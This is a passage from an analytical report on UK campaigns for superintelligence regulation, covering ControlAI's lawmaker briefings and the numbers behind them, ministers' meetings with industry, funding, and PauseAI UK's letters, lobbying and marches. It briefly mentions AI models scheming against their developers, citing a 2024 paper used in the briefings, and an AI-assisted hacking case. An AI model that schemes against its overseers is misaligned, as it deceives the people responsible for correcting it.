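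| Lords version of NC12 | Tabled text | Not counted | Government opposed; no vote reported |
| Sobel's bill | Tabled text | Sobel; the letter's signatories | Government opposed; result of 13 November listing unclear |
| Letter to Burnham | Signatures | More than 70 MPs and peers | Request refused |
| Human rights report | Committee report | Cross-party committee | No AI bill announced |
| *Guardrails for Growth* | Committee report | Cross-party committee | No AI bill announced |
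| Manchester Compact | Government commitment | Prime minister | Negotiations to come |

In an article in July, Sobel wrote that over 125 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's call for binding regulation. About 70 signed the letter asking for a particular bill, and 11 MPs backed the emergency switch. The numbers probably shrink partly because the proposals become more specific, but the groups are not comparable. Supporters can join a campaign over many months, only MPs could add their names to NC12, and ministers don't sign backbench amendments. Someone could also want a ban but think the switch badly designed.

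Parliamentarians' positions depend less on party than one might expect. Conservatives led the January debate on MI5's warning and made both of its explicit calls for a prohibition, but three weeks later a Conservative frontbencher made the most forceful argument against a one-sided moratorium. The motion for a moratorium and the bill both came from Labour members, and Labour ministers turned them down. Both Liberal Democrats who spoke on 29 January wanted a moratorium or prohibition, but two speakers can't establish a party's position. Crossbenchers disagreed among themselves.

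Holding office, or hoping to, seems to matter more. The Labour ministers and Conservative frontbenchers who spoke in January all said international action was needed, but none supported a ban. Former ministers, who no longer have to defend a government's record or find money for a regulator, were well represented among the letter's signatories. This pattern comes from a small number of people who chose to speak or sign. If either House votes on a ban, party leaders will have to decide whether to tell their members how to vote, and the result could be quite different.

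## Briefing lawmakers one by one: ControlAI's record

The supporters listed under ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt, who opened the two Lords debates of January 2026, and Alex Sobel, who introduced the superintelligence bill. The group won many of its supporters in private meetings that left no public record, so most of what outsiders know about how it persuaded them comes from its own staff and people close to them.

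### From a cold email to a speech

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff write specific policies against superintelligence, explain the danger to everyone involved in making law, and ask each of them to take a public position. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the most detailed assessment of the campaign so far. It describes the work with politicians as a funnel with five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament.

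García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is the best source on the meetings themselves. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI and briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

At first she looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and there were few of them. Writing to those with no obvious interest worked better than she had expected. When an office didn't reply she wrote again, often several times, because she thought success depended largely on her email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Some people thanked her for persisting. After each meeting she tried to ask whether a colleague might also be interested.

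A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two staff members usually lead it. García Martínez begins by showing the politician the 2023 extinction statement and who signed it. She reasons that if a stranger from a campaign group announced that AI could kill everyone, the politician would ask how, and the stranger would have to prove it on the spot. Seeing the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of AI companies makes people want to know why they are worried.

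She then explains why developers don't fully understand the systems they train. She cites *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*, a 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues, as evidence of misbehaviour. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them. The pitch has to be simple enough to repeat, since politicians don't want to defend a campaign they can't explain to a constituent.

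This order is probably effective, but the politician learns who is worried before learning why, and might sign out of respect for the people named. The comparison with aircraft also supports a milder policy than the government ban on superintelligence that ControlAI mainly wants, because regulators license aircraft that pass their tests.

After briefing lawmakers, ControlAI asks them to sign the statement and then encourages them to speak publicly. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that resulted from the briefings. The former defence secretary Des Browne went further than the statement he had signed. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne (2026) argued that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because none has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. The last step is action in Parliament,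 which so far consists of the January debates and the amendments and bill that ControlAI helped to draft.

### Why the statement says "extinction"

The four-sentence campaign statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science, growth and public services, from superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". It concludes that Britain can have the benefits and reduce the risks if it keeps its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

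When ControlAI first showed this text to some MPs and parliamentary staffers, they said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word because leading researchers describe the danger that way, and because García Martínez thinks campaigners who believe humanity could die out don't help politicians by hiding that belief. The group also didn't want to drop its central message on the advice of a handful of people, though it would have changed a minor detail more readily.

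The advice was wrong as a prediction, since more than 100 parliamentarians signed. But that doesn't show that the word "extinction" helped, because ControlAI doesn't appear to have tried a version without it. A statement about losing control of AI might have attracted more signatures. In the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction was the least compelling of six themes, though the participants were members of the public who hadn't been briefed for 45 minutes beforehand. The stronger word may also be worth using even if fewer politicians sign, because those who have signed a text about extinction have less reason to avoid the subject later.

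The statement is also easier to sign than the word "extinction" suggests. Its first sentence only reports what other people have said, so an MP can accept it without agreeing with them. Its last sentence asks the government to keep a promise from Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing party policy, and an opposition MP can point to a broken promise. The statement doesn't mention a ban. lgonza describes the signatories as recognising AI extinction risk, which goes slightly further than the text.

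### What the advisers found in Parliament

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Mostly they had used a chatbot now and then, for example to help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but few had followed the debate about risk. Her estimate is one adviser's impression rather than a survey result, and it leaves out parliamentarians who turned down a meeting.

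She thinks the main obstacle is a lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their days on constituents' problems, and some peers have no dedicated staff, so hardly anyone in these offices can spend long researching AI. Several MPs and staffers told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad to hear from somebody about the risks.

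Some had assumptions that took a while to come out. One parliamentarian thought that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers. A staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Another, defeatist reaction was that if governments can't get videos of suicides off the internet, they have little hope of managing superintelligence. García Martínez answers that this is a reason to act before anyone builds it.

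Some also suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She calls this a fair concern, but replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

The shortage of time helps the method work, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of independent judgement. A politician with no one to check the claims hears one side and may have to decide soon afterwards whether to sign. García Martínez's account ends with eight articles she has shared with parliamentarians. Judging by their headlines, none makes the sceptics' case, though technology companies don't usually bring their critics' articles to meetings either.

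### Signatures, meetings and a puzzle

By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about three advisers from its staff of 9 to 15 worked on the British parliamentary campaign. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not support the campaign before meeting ControlAI signed afterwards.

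The list has grown fairly steadily. ControlAI (2025) announced Zac Goldsmith as the 90th signatory on 11 November 2025, less than a week after the total was 85. The list passed 100 a month later, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It gained 35 names between 11 November and 5 May, or about six a month.

The published figure hardly changed after that. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put it at more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave it as "over 125" on 21 August. Perhaps recruitment had slowed while staff worked on the bill, or nobody had updated the number. The total may include people who have since left office, because Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, two days after lgonza's count.

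The group's own accounts give different dates for the start of the briefings: September, November and December 2024. lgonza uses December. The choice of date noticeably affects how fast the campaign looks.

The figures for signatures and meetings are also hard to reconcile. lgonza says that the 125 signatories "came from 160+ meetings". At a success rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings with different uncommitted politicians would have produced about 78 signatures. The real number was probably lower, because some of the meetings were with the prime minister's office or with people who already supported the campaign. Getting all 125 signatures at that rate would have taken about 258 meetings with uncommitted politicians.

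So at least a third of the signatories probably signed without a briefing changing their position. lgonza says that some signed by email or before their meeting properly started, and attributes roughly 5–10 signatures to emails from ControlAI's supporters. That leaves more than 35 signatories to explain. Colleagues may have persuaded them, or they may have already agreed and only needed to be asked. If so, ControlAI still deserves credit for finding them, but less for changing their minds.

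The success rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and someone who gives 45 minutes to a group worried about superintelligence is probably more sympathetic than someone who ignores its email. ControlAI doesn't seem to have published how many people it approached, so outsiders can't work out the rate for everyone it contacted.

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that about one in three of those she met had signed. A year later the overall rate had reached 48.5%, which implies a rate of around 60% for the later meetings if the two figures count the same thing. The increase could be due to practice, a longer list of respectable names, more news about AI, or people from the early meetings who signed months afterwards.

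ControlAI could test its effect quite cheaply by putting the politicians it had not yet approached in random order, contacting the first half, and waiting six months before contacting the rest. If the first half signed and spoke about superintelligence much more often than the second half during those six months, ControlAI's contact would be the likely reason.

### Was it unusually fast?

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient in the group. Two of the eight can't be compared directly, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign was recruiting local councillors and Greenpeace was collecting pledges from voters. The table works out rates for the other six from lgonza's figures. "Staff" means people working on Parliament, and most of these numbers are estimates.

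| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all signatories | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | about 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
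| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

Zero Hour is the closest match, since it is also a small organisation that asks individual parliamentarians to back a specific position. ControlAI gained supporters at a rate of 94 a year (125 ÷ 16 × 12), about twice Zero Hour's 45 (246 ÷ 5.5). But Zero Hour's supporters are all MPs or peers, and ControlAI's rate falls to 70 without its devolved signatories. If the briefings began in September 2024, the campaign had run for 20 months by May 2026, and the rate for MPs and peers was about 56 a year.

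The claim about efficiency is weaker. lgonza says direct briefings produced more endorsements per parliamentary adviser than Zero Hour's grassroots method, but ControlAI's 31 a year falls within Zero Hour's range of 22–45, which is based on an estimated one or two staff. Zero Hour also depends on about 15 people in total, mostly volunteers, and more than 75,000 registered supporters, so direct briefing may be easier to set up quickly, even if it isn't more productive per adviser.

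Averages over different lengths of time can also mislead, because the most sympathetic politicians tend to sign early. A campaign in its second year will usually look faster than one in its sixth. It would be fairer to compare the first 16 months of each.

lgonza also reports that ControlAI had reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, slightly ahead of the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge. For 125 people to be 8.9%, there would have to be only about 1,400 parliamentarians. The Commons has 650 members and the Lords roughly 800, and before the May elections the devolved legislatures had 279 between them. The total is about 1,730, which makes the share 7.2%. At Westminster alone it was about 6.4%. ControlAI's lead over the Palestine campaign nearly disappears, and that campaign took two months.

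The authors argue that ControlAI was at a disadvantage because it had no insiders among its founders, no existing contacts and no public opinion behind it. They are partly right, since few politicians had thought about superintelligence in 2024, whereas Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. But García Martínez used ControlAI's YouGov poll to show politicians that the public cared. The campaign also had a manifesto promise to quote and a ready-made statement from the heads of the main AI companies. A new subject can also be easier in one respect, because parties haven't yet told their members what to think about it.

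lgonza and the co-author declare an obvious potential conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI supplied some of the data privately and commented on a draft. The authors deserve credit for saying so and for inviting criticism, and they chose comparators that were mostly well known and successful, which should have made ControlAI look worse. But they also chose them themselves, from a long history of British campaigns, and decided which advantages to count. The post ends by recommending that people give ControlAI more money.

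On balance, the campaign was fast for a small group with a strange-sounding subject. The evidence doesn't support ranking it first.

### What a signature is worth

Parliament has not yet held a recorded vote on superintelligence, so nobody knows how many signatories would vote against their party on it. lgonza accepts that signatures are not the same as influence on policy, and that some of these politicians might have reached similar views without a briefing. But lgonza still says it is clear that ControlAI was the major contributor to parliamentarians speaking out, because nothing comparable had happened in other countries. Britain also differed from those countries because it had hosted the Bletchley Park summit and founded the AI Security Institute, which weakens this argument. Canada provides better evidence, since ControlAI used the same method there and had more than 30 supporters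 by August.

The signatories want different things. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, signed the statement but did not support a ban when he spoke for the Conservative front bench in January. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and campaign spokesperson, told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also investing seriously in Britain's own AI. Someone could support those aims and still think Sobel's bill goes too far.

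ControlAI has also changed how it describes the list. The statement that supporters signed calls for binding regulation. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says they recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and by August the home page listed them as backers of its campaign to prevent extinction, beneath a call to prohibit superintelligence. A politician who signed in early 2025 to get Labour's promised AI bill might be surprised by this use of their name.

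The party balance is another reason for caution. Of the 44 MPs whom ControlAI named on its site in May, 13 belonged to the SNP, Plaid Cymru or the Greens, which together won only 17 of the 650 seats at the 2024 election. Every Plaid and Green MP elected that year had signed. About 25 of the 44 were Labour, out of around 400 Labour MPs, and three were Conservatives. Introductions from colleagues probably work well in small parties, where everyone knows everyone, but their votes seldom decide whether a government bill passes.

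lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with the Conservative Environment Network and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. The network fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election because it had recruited from only one party. ControlAI's list includes more than one party, so it should survive a change of government better. The Big Ask got 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign an early day motion, which lgonza regards as a low-commitment act. A climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the campaign began. Signing ControlAI's statement may be a stronger commitment, but only about 7% of MPs supported it, and a weak commitment from most of the Commons can put more pressure on a government than a strong one from a few dozen members.

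However, the total may understate what ControlAI achieved, because a single committed member can start a debate or introduce a bill. There is no published account of whether a briefing persuaded Sobel to take up the subject, but if one did, that meeting mattered more than most of the other signatures combined.

The September letter to Burnham is a better measure of support for a ban. It had more than 70 signatories, a smaller drop than one might expect from the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. The two groups overlap but aren't identical. Stan lists the broadcaster Floella Benjamin among the letter's signatories, and she was not among the names on ControlAI's site in May. The letter came three days after Coxon's resignation, so some people may have signed because of the news when a briefing alone would not have persuaded them.

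### The industry's meetings with ministers

ControlAI focuses mostly on backbenchers, while AI companies have far more contact with ministers than it does. From official records for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. DSIT, the department responsible for AI, had 314 meetings with the industry or its supporters and none with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there.

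The comparison of 530 meetings with one is lopsided because it sets more than 50 organisations against a single group. If there were 50, they averaged ten or eleven meetings each, which is still about ten times as many as ControlAI had. But companies that employ thousands of people and plan large investments in Britain would expect to see ministers more often than a campaign group with 15 staff. Many of the meetings may also have been about data centres or jobs and had nothing to do with extinction.

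The more useful figure is the balance at DSIT, where lgonza says industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. The post's figures are slightly inconsistent. One chart gives a total of 350 meetings, which would leave 36 for everybody outside the industry and fits the ratio. But elsewhere the post gives the non-industry total as 28, which would make the ratio about 11 to 1. On either count, ministers heard from industry far more than from universities, charities and campaigners combined.

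lgonza gives several caveats. The table compares access to ministers with a campaign that was mainly briefing backbenchers, so it isn't like for like. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence. The records also leave out special advisers, informal contact and MPs' own meetings, which means that they miss much of the industry's lobbying. They would miss some of ControlAI's work for the same reason, including most of its briefings.

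These figures fit the pattern in Parliament, where dozens of backbenchers wanted a law and ministers refused one. But they don't show that the meetings caused the refusal. A government that had staked its economic plans on AI would have wanted to meet the companies often and been wary of regulating them, even if the companies had never mentioned regulation.

### Who pays for it

Little is publicly known about ControlAI's funding. City AM named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as one of the group's backers. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk and not a very strong source, says ControlAI had disclosed no major funders and was trying to raise £1 million around the start of 2026. It also describes the group as a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can lobby freely and doesn't have to name its donors publicly. According to TechRadar, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, previously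 worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. Longterm Wiki says ControlAI grew out of that company.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of ControlAI's own funding. Freethink's complaint that reporters ignore the wider movement's wealthy donors applies at least partly to ControlAI, since Tallinn has funded work on existential risk for many years. A politician who hears from several groups that share a donor may think they reached their conclusions separately.

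The accusation that extinction warnings serve the biggest AI companies doesn't fit ControlAI well. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, one of those companies. But ControlAI wants to criminalise building what Anthropic and its rivals say they are trying to build, and an investor seeking a return would be unlikely to fund that.

ControlAI doesn't seem to have publicly answered criticism of its donors. When the subject is money and influence, Miotti talks about lobbying by AI companies, which is a reasonable complaint but doesn't show who supports his own group. Publishing a list of large donations would solve most of the problem.

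A published budget would also help readers judge lgonza's main recommendation. In the post, lgonza calls ControlAI's outreach to lawmakers one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but gives the number of staff and no costs. If a year's work had cost £1 million and brought in 94 signatures, each signature would have cost about £10,600. The briefings alone would have cost less, because most of the staff were doing other things. The post also has no estimate of how much a signature changes the chance of a law, or of how much the law would reduce the risk, and readers would need both to judge whether the signatures were cheap.

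## Grassroots campaigning and constituency lobbying

In constituency lobbying, people press their own MP by email, by letter or in person. By convention MPs deal only with people who live in their constituency, so a retired teacher with no technical training can get an appointment that an AI researcher from the next town can't. ControlAI also pays advisers to brief politicians, but unlike the volunteers, they usually don't have a vote in the politician's constituency.

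### What volunteers do

Email is the easiest way to lobby an MP. ControlAI's *Write to your MP* takes a postcode and generates an email to the user's MP. PauseAI UK has a similar "email builder" and says people can use it to request a meeting in 60 seconds. Alistair Stewart, a PauseAI volunteer in London, has hosted online sessions about once a month at which people write to their MPs together. PauseAI says six people attended one of them.

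A surgery appointment takes more nerve. The volunteer usually has 10 to 15 minutes to explain superintelligence to an MP whose previous appointment may have been about housing repairs.

On a lobby day, a group asks its supporters to visit Parliament at the same time and see their own MPs. Anyone without an appointment can ask for an immediate meeting by filling in a "green card", which staff take to the MP in the Commons chamber. MPs who are elsewhere or busy may not come out.

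When many constituents send an MP similar campaign emails, staff commonly write one reply and send it to everyone, often restating the party's position. This takes little time, so the number of emails sent is a poor measure of how many MPs have thought about the subject.

### PauseAI UK's volunteers and money

PauseAI UK is small, and Joseph Miller, who runs it while studying for a doctorate at Oxford, is fairly open about this. Most of the figures come from his *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) and the discussion below it. About 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably attend an event when asked.

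PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global, the international organisation, had paid for everything but could do so only until the end of June 2026. In a funding appeal, PauseAI UK said it had raised around £13,000 in two months, enough for about three months at its minimum level of spending. At that rate, donations would total £78,000 a year, roughly three-quarters of its costs.

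Miller hopes eventually to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in each constituency who would all ask to see their MP when AI came up. Twenty in each of the 650 constituencies would be 13,000. The group had 100 reliable volunteers, fewer than one for every six constituencies. He put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20% with the existing staff and 50% with a staff of ten.

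The group has had a lot of access to Parliament for its size. It proposed and helped to organise the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025, sent all MPs a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that the MPs Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam used its notes. Mohamed later tabled one of its amendments to the cyber bill and asked for its advice on questions to ministers.

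The review also says that a screening in Parliament of a documentary about a Californian AI bill "helped to inform MPs and Peers". But when a reader asked how many had come, Miller said two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise made in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), Google had promised to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to disclose how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part.

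Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, which had the story first, a Google manager said on 3 April that there was no report because the release was "experimental", although the company had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier. Google published a brief model card, a document describing a model and its testing, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages of test results, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

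The letter demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which government agencies and other outsiders tested each model and when.

Volunteers emailed their own MPs asking them to sign. News reports gave the total as 60, but the published list has 63 names:

| Signatories | Number |
|---|---|
| MPs | 14 |
| Members of the Lords, including two bishops | 22 |
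| Members of the Scottish Parliament | 10 |
| Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 |
| Members of the Welsh Parliament | 7 |

The 14 MPs included all four Greens and all four Plaid Cymru members elected in 2024. About a third of the signatures came from members of the Lords, who have no constituents, so constituency lobbying can't explain those. PauseAI UK hasn't said how many of the other signatories had heard from a constituent before signing.

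The letter was probably easier to sign than ControlAI's statement. A politician can ask a company to keep its word without having a view on extinction, although the letter says that leading researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, objected to releasing a model as an experiment. Speaking to TIME, he compared it to a car maker asking the public for feedback when the brakes don't work.

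Google denied breaking its promise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company's models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI". But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it. The company had previously failed to answer a journalist's question about this. The disclosure is the clearest result of the campaign, though TIME's reporter deserves some of the credit.

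Google published its report late and did not name its testers, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency. Giving AISI late access is less clearly a breach, because the commitments required outside evaluators only "as appropriate". Other companies had similar or worse lapses. OpenAI released a tool called Deep Research 22 days before publishing its safety report, the same delay as Google's model card, and xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. Miller told TIME that he chose Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

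In his review, he hints at a bigger result, noting that Google gave AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have contributed, but Google had let the institute evaluate earlier Gemini models, according to Fortune (2025), so it may simply have returned to its usual practice. Google was also developing a closer partnership with AISI, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that December. In the same announcement, it named three companies that had helped to test Gemini 3. This partly met the letter's third demand, but Google had already named the same three to TIME as testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

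In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether AISI had received the same early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, as Parallel Parliament records. Outsiders therefore still rely largely on the companies to find out which models were tested and by whom.

### The campaign to make developers liable

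In spring 2026 PauseAI UK began campaigning for a law that would make AI companies legally responsible when their models enable severe harm, such as an attack on national infrastructure. It wrote an open letter to the prime minister for MPs to sign, with a policy briefing. Miller thought the law was the most useful one Britain could realistically pass in the short term.

One of the group's examples was a February 2026 case in which one person used commercially available AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal the personal data of "195 million citizens". Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure presumably counts records rather than citizens, and a sceptical MP could easily spot the mistake.

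English law already covers some harms from AI. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has identified various circumstances in which businesses could face claims. A new law would make the most difference where a criminal misuses a model. For example, a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may find it hard to prove that the developer should pay as well as the hacker.

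Liability is a weak remedy for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue and a company can't pay damages greater than its assets. But the prospect of large claims over smaller disasters might make developers more careful with dangerous models. Miller also values milder campaigns because they give the group credibility with politicians, which it can use later to argue for a pause.

The lobby day was on Tuesday 23 June, from 1pm to 4pm. The event page showed 12 people registered, but attendance could have been higher because nobody needed to register to enter Parliament. Three constituents from Oxford expected about ten minutes with their MP and got 45. One of them, who had never written to an MP before, found the MP sympathetic but often worried about different things. The MP hadn't read the letter and made no promise that day, but signed it afterwards. This is an account of only one meeting,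 and someone whose meeting went less well would have had less reason to write about it.

No liability law had followed by early December. The business committee's November report recommended clear responsibility along the AI supply chain, which is close to what PauseAI UK wanted, but no public evidence links the recommendation to the campaign.

### Ten thousand emails

ControlAI has a much larger pool of people who might write to an MP, with a mailing list that lgonza puts at more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. By May 2026 the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with about 5 to 10 signatures on the campaign statement. That is roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, or 4% to 8% of the statement's 125 signatures.

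It is hard to tell whether the emails caused those signatures. An MP might hear from four constituents in March, get an invitation from ControlAI in April, listen to a colleague's speech in May and sign in June. Any of the first three could have persuaded the MP, and lgonza doesn't explain how ControlAI decides which to credit. The estimate may be too high, because some of the MPs might have signed anyway. It could also be too low if constituents' emails persuaded MPs to accept a briefing, since ControlAI would probably then credit the briefing.

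The figure of 10,000 emails is also hard to interpret. ControlAI's tools let people write to journalists as well as politicians, and lgonza doesn't say whether the total includes those messages. If all of them went to MPs, each MP would have received about 15 on average, few enough for a busy office to overlook.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law was a much larger effort. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or about 300 for each MP, and the campaign's early day motion received 412 signatures. That is about 490 writers per signature, which looks two to four times better than ControlAI's rate. But the motion was easier to sign, and more than 100 organisations backed the campaign, so the letters don't account for all of the signatures.

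### From two protesters to several hundred

The table lists the main London protests by PauseAI supporters.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind's office | 2 | Stop developing more powerful AI |
| 13 May 2024 | The science department, DSIT | About 20 | Leaders at the Seoul summit should face the risks |
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind's office | A few dozen | Google should keep its Seoul promises |
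| 28 February 2026 | From OpenAI's office to Google's | About 300 at its peak | Company heads should publicly support a pause |
| 15 September 2026 | Downing Street | Unclear | The government should act against the AI race |
| 21 November 2026 | From near the BBC to Downing Street | "Hundreds" | Tighter regulation and a halt to frontier development |

Stewart organised the first protest, and Miller was the only other person there, Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The 2024 figure comes from ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). The 2024 protest was part of an international day of action, which reached 13 countries according to *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024).

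In 2025 the protesters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind, with a judge and jury, according to Al Jazeera. They accused the company of neglecting safety tests and ignoring promises it had made in Seoul. Google responded that it was committed to developing AI safely. The open letter made much the same complaint two months later.

Estimates of turnout at the February 2026 march vary widely. PauseAI (2026) said more than 300 people came. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 at the peak and reported a co-organiser's figure of 500 for the whole day. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking piece in the *Spectator*, Evans (2026) counted 100 at the opening rally. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed to have marched with "thousands". Miller's own figure is 300, but he calls it highly uncertain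 because the crowd was too big to see all at once.

He has said attendance doubles about every seven months, though he later told a reader not to take the exact number seriously. At that rate, the February turnout would have grown to a little over 700 by 21 November. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports only that hundreds came, which is consistent with either fast growth or no growth.

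The November turnout looks small beside the surge in interest two months earlier. Foot reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in a few days. *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report republished by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, gives lower figures for people offering to volunteer. After the Hugging Face break-in, their number doubled to about 100 a week, and it reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. These figures seem to cover PauseAI's groups in 17 countries. Foot's total may include people who only joined a mailing list or signed a petition, which would explain the difference.

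Miller told Foot that PauseAI had grown steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". This fits the group's strategy of giving people who are already worried something to do. He writes in his review that convincing more of the public isn't what PauseAI UK does best, since other organisations already spend heavily on that and progress in AI will bring in most of its members. The group can therefore take credit for organising the marchers, but by its own account much of their alarm came from events.

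The review also describes a scenario in which a serious but survivable AI disaster is followed by a march of a million people, and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause. One reader put the chance of this at about 0.5%, multiplying 0.5 for continued growth in the protests by 0.1 for the disaster and 0.1 for the government's response. Miller replied that the last two aren't independent, because a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster, and put the chance of the disaster nearer 0.3. The break-in at Hugging Face was a mild test of the idea, since it was much less serious than the disaster in the scenario, and the march that followed drew far fewer than a million people.

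The protests have had respectable press coverage for their size. The *Independent*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *MIT Technology Review* covered the February march, though it competed for attention with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and with war in Iran. In November, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quoted three marchers, all of whom talked about extinction. One of them, Chris, called cybersecurity a massive but separate concern, a distinction that news reports often fail to make.

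### Marching with people who have other worries

PauseAI UK shared the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group that concentrates on harms AI is already causing. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set it up. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to decide policy, to have binding power over AI. In a joint statement, summarised in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the marchers asked the government for both the assemblies and a global pause on frontier research.

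The march also drew people with other causes. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres around the country that weekend, supported it. Transformer's reporter often heard marchers mention data centres and water, and met three makers of picture books who said AI was scraping their work and replacing them. One had spent six hours on a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A speaker who had beaten Apple in court over its app store hardly mentioned AI. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a similar mix of scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren in the wider movement.

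Some people who had come because of extinction risk disliked this. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. The protester thought most of the speeches were "dumb", objected to a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement, and felt that the march had mostly become a generic complaint about big technology companies. At the assembly afterwards, people at another table reported that the one thing they could all agree on was that users should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

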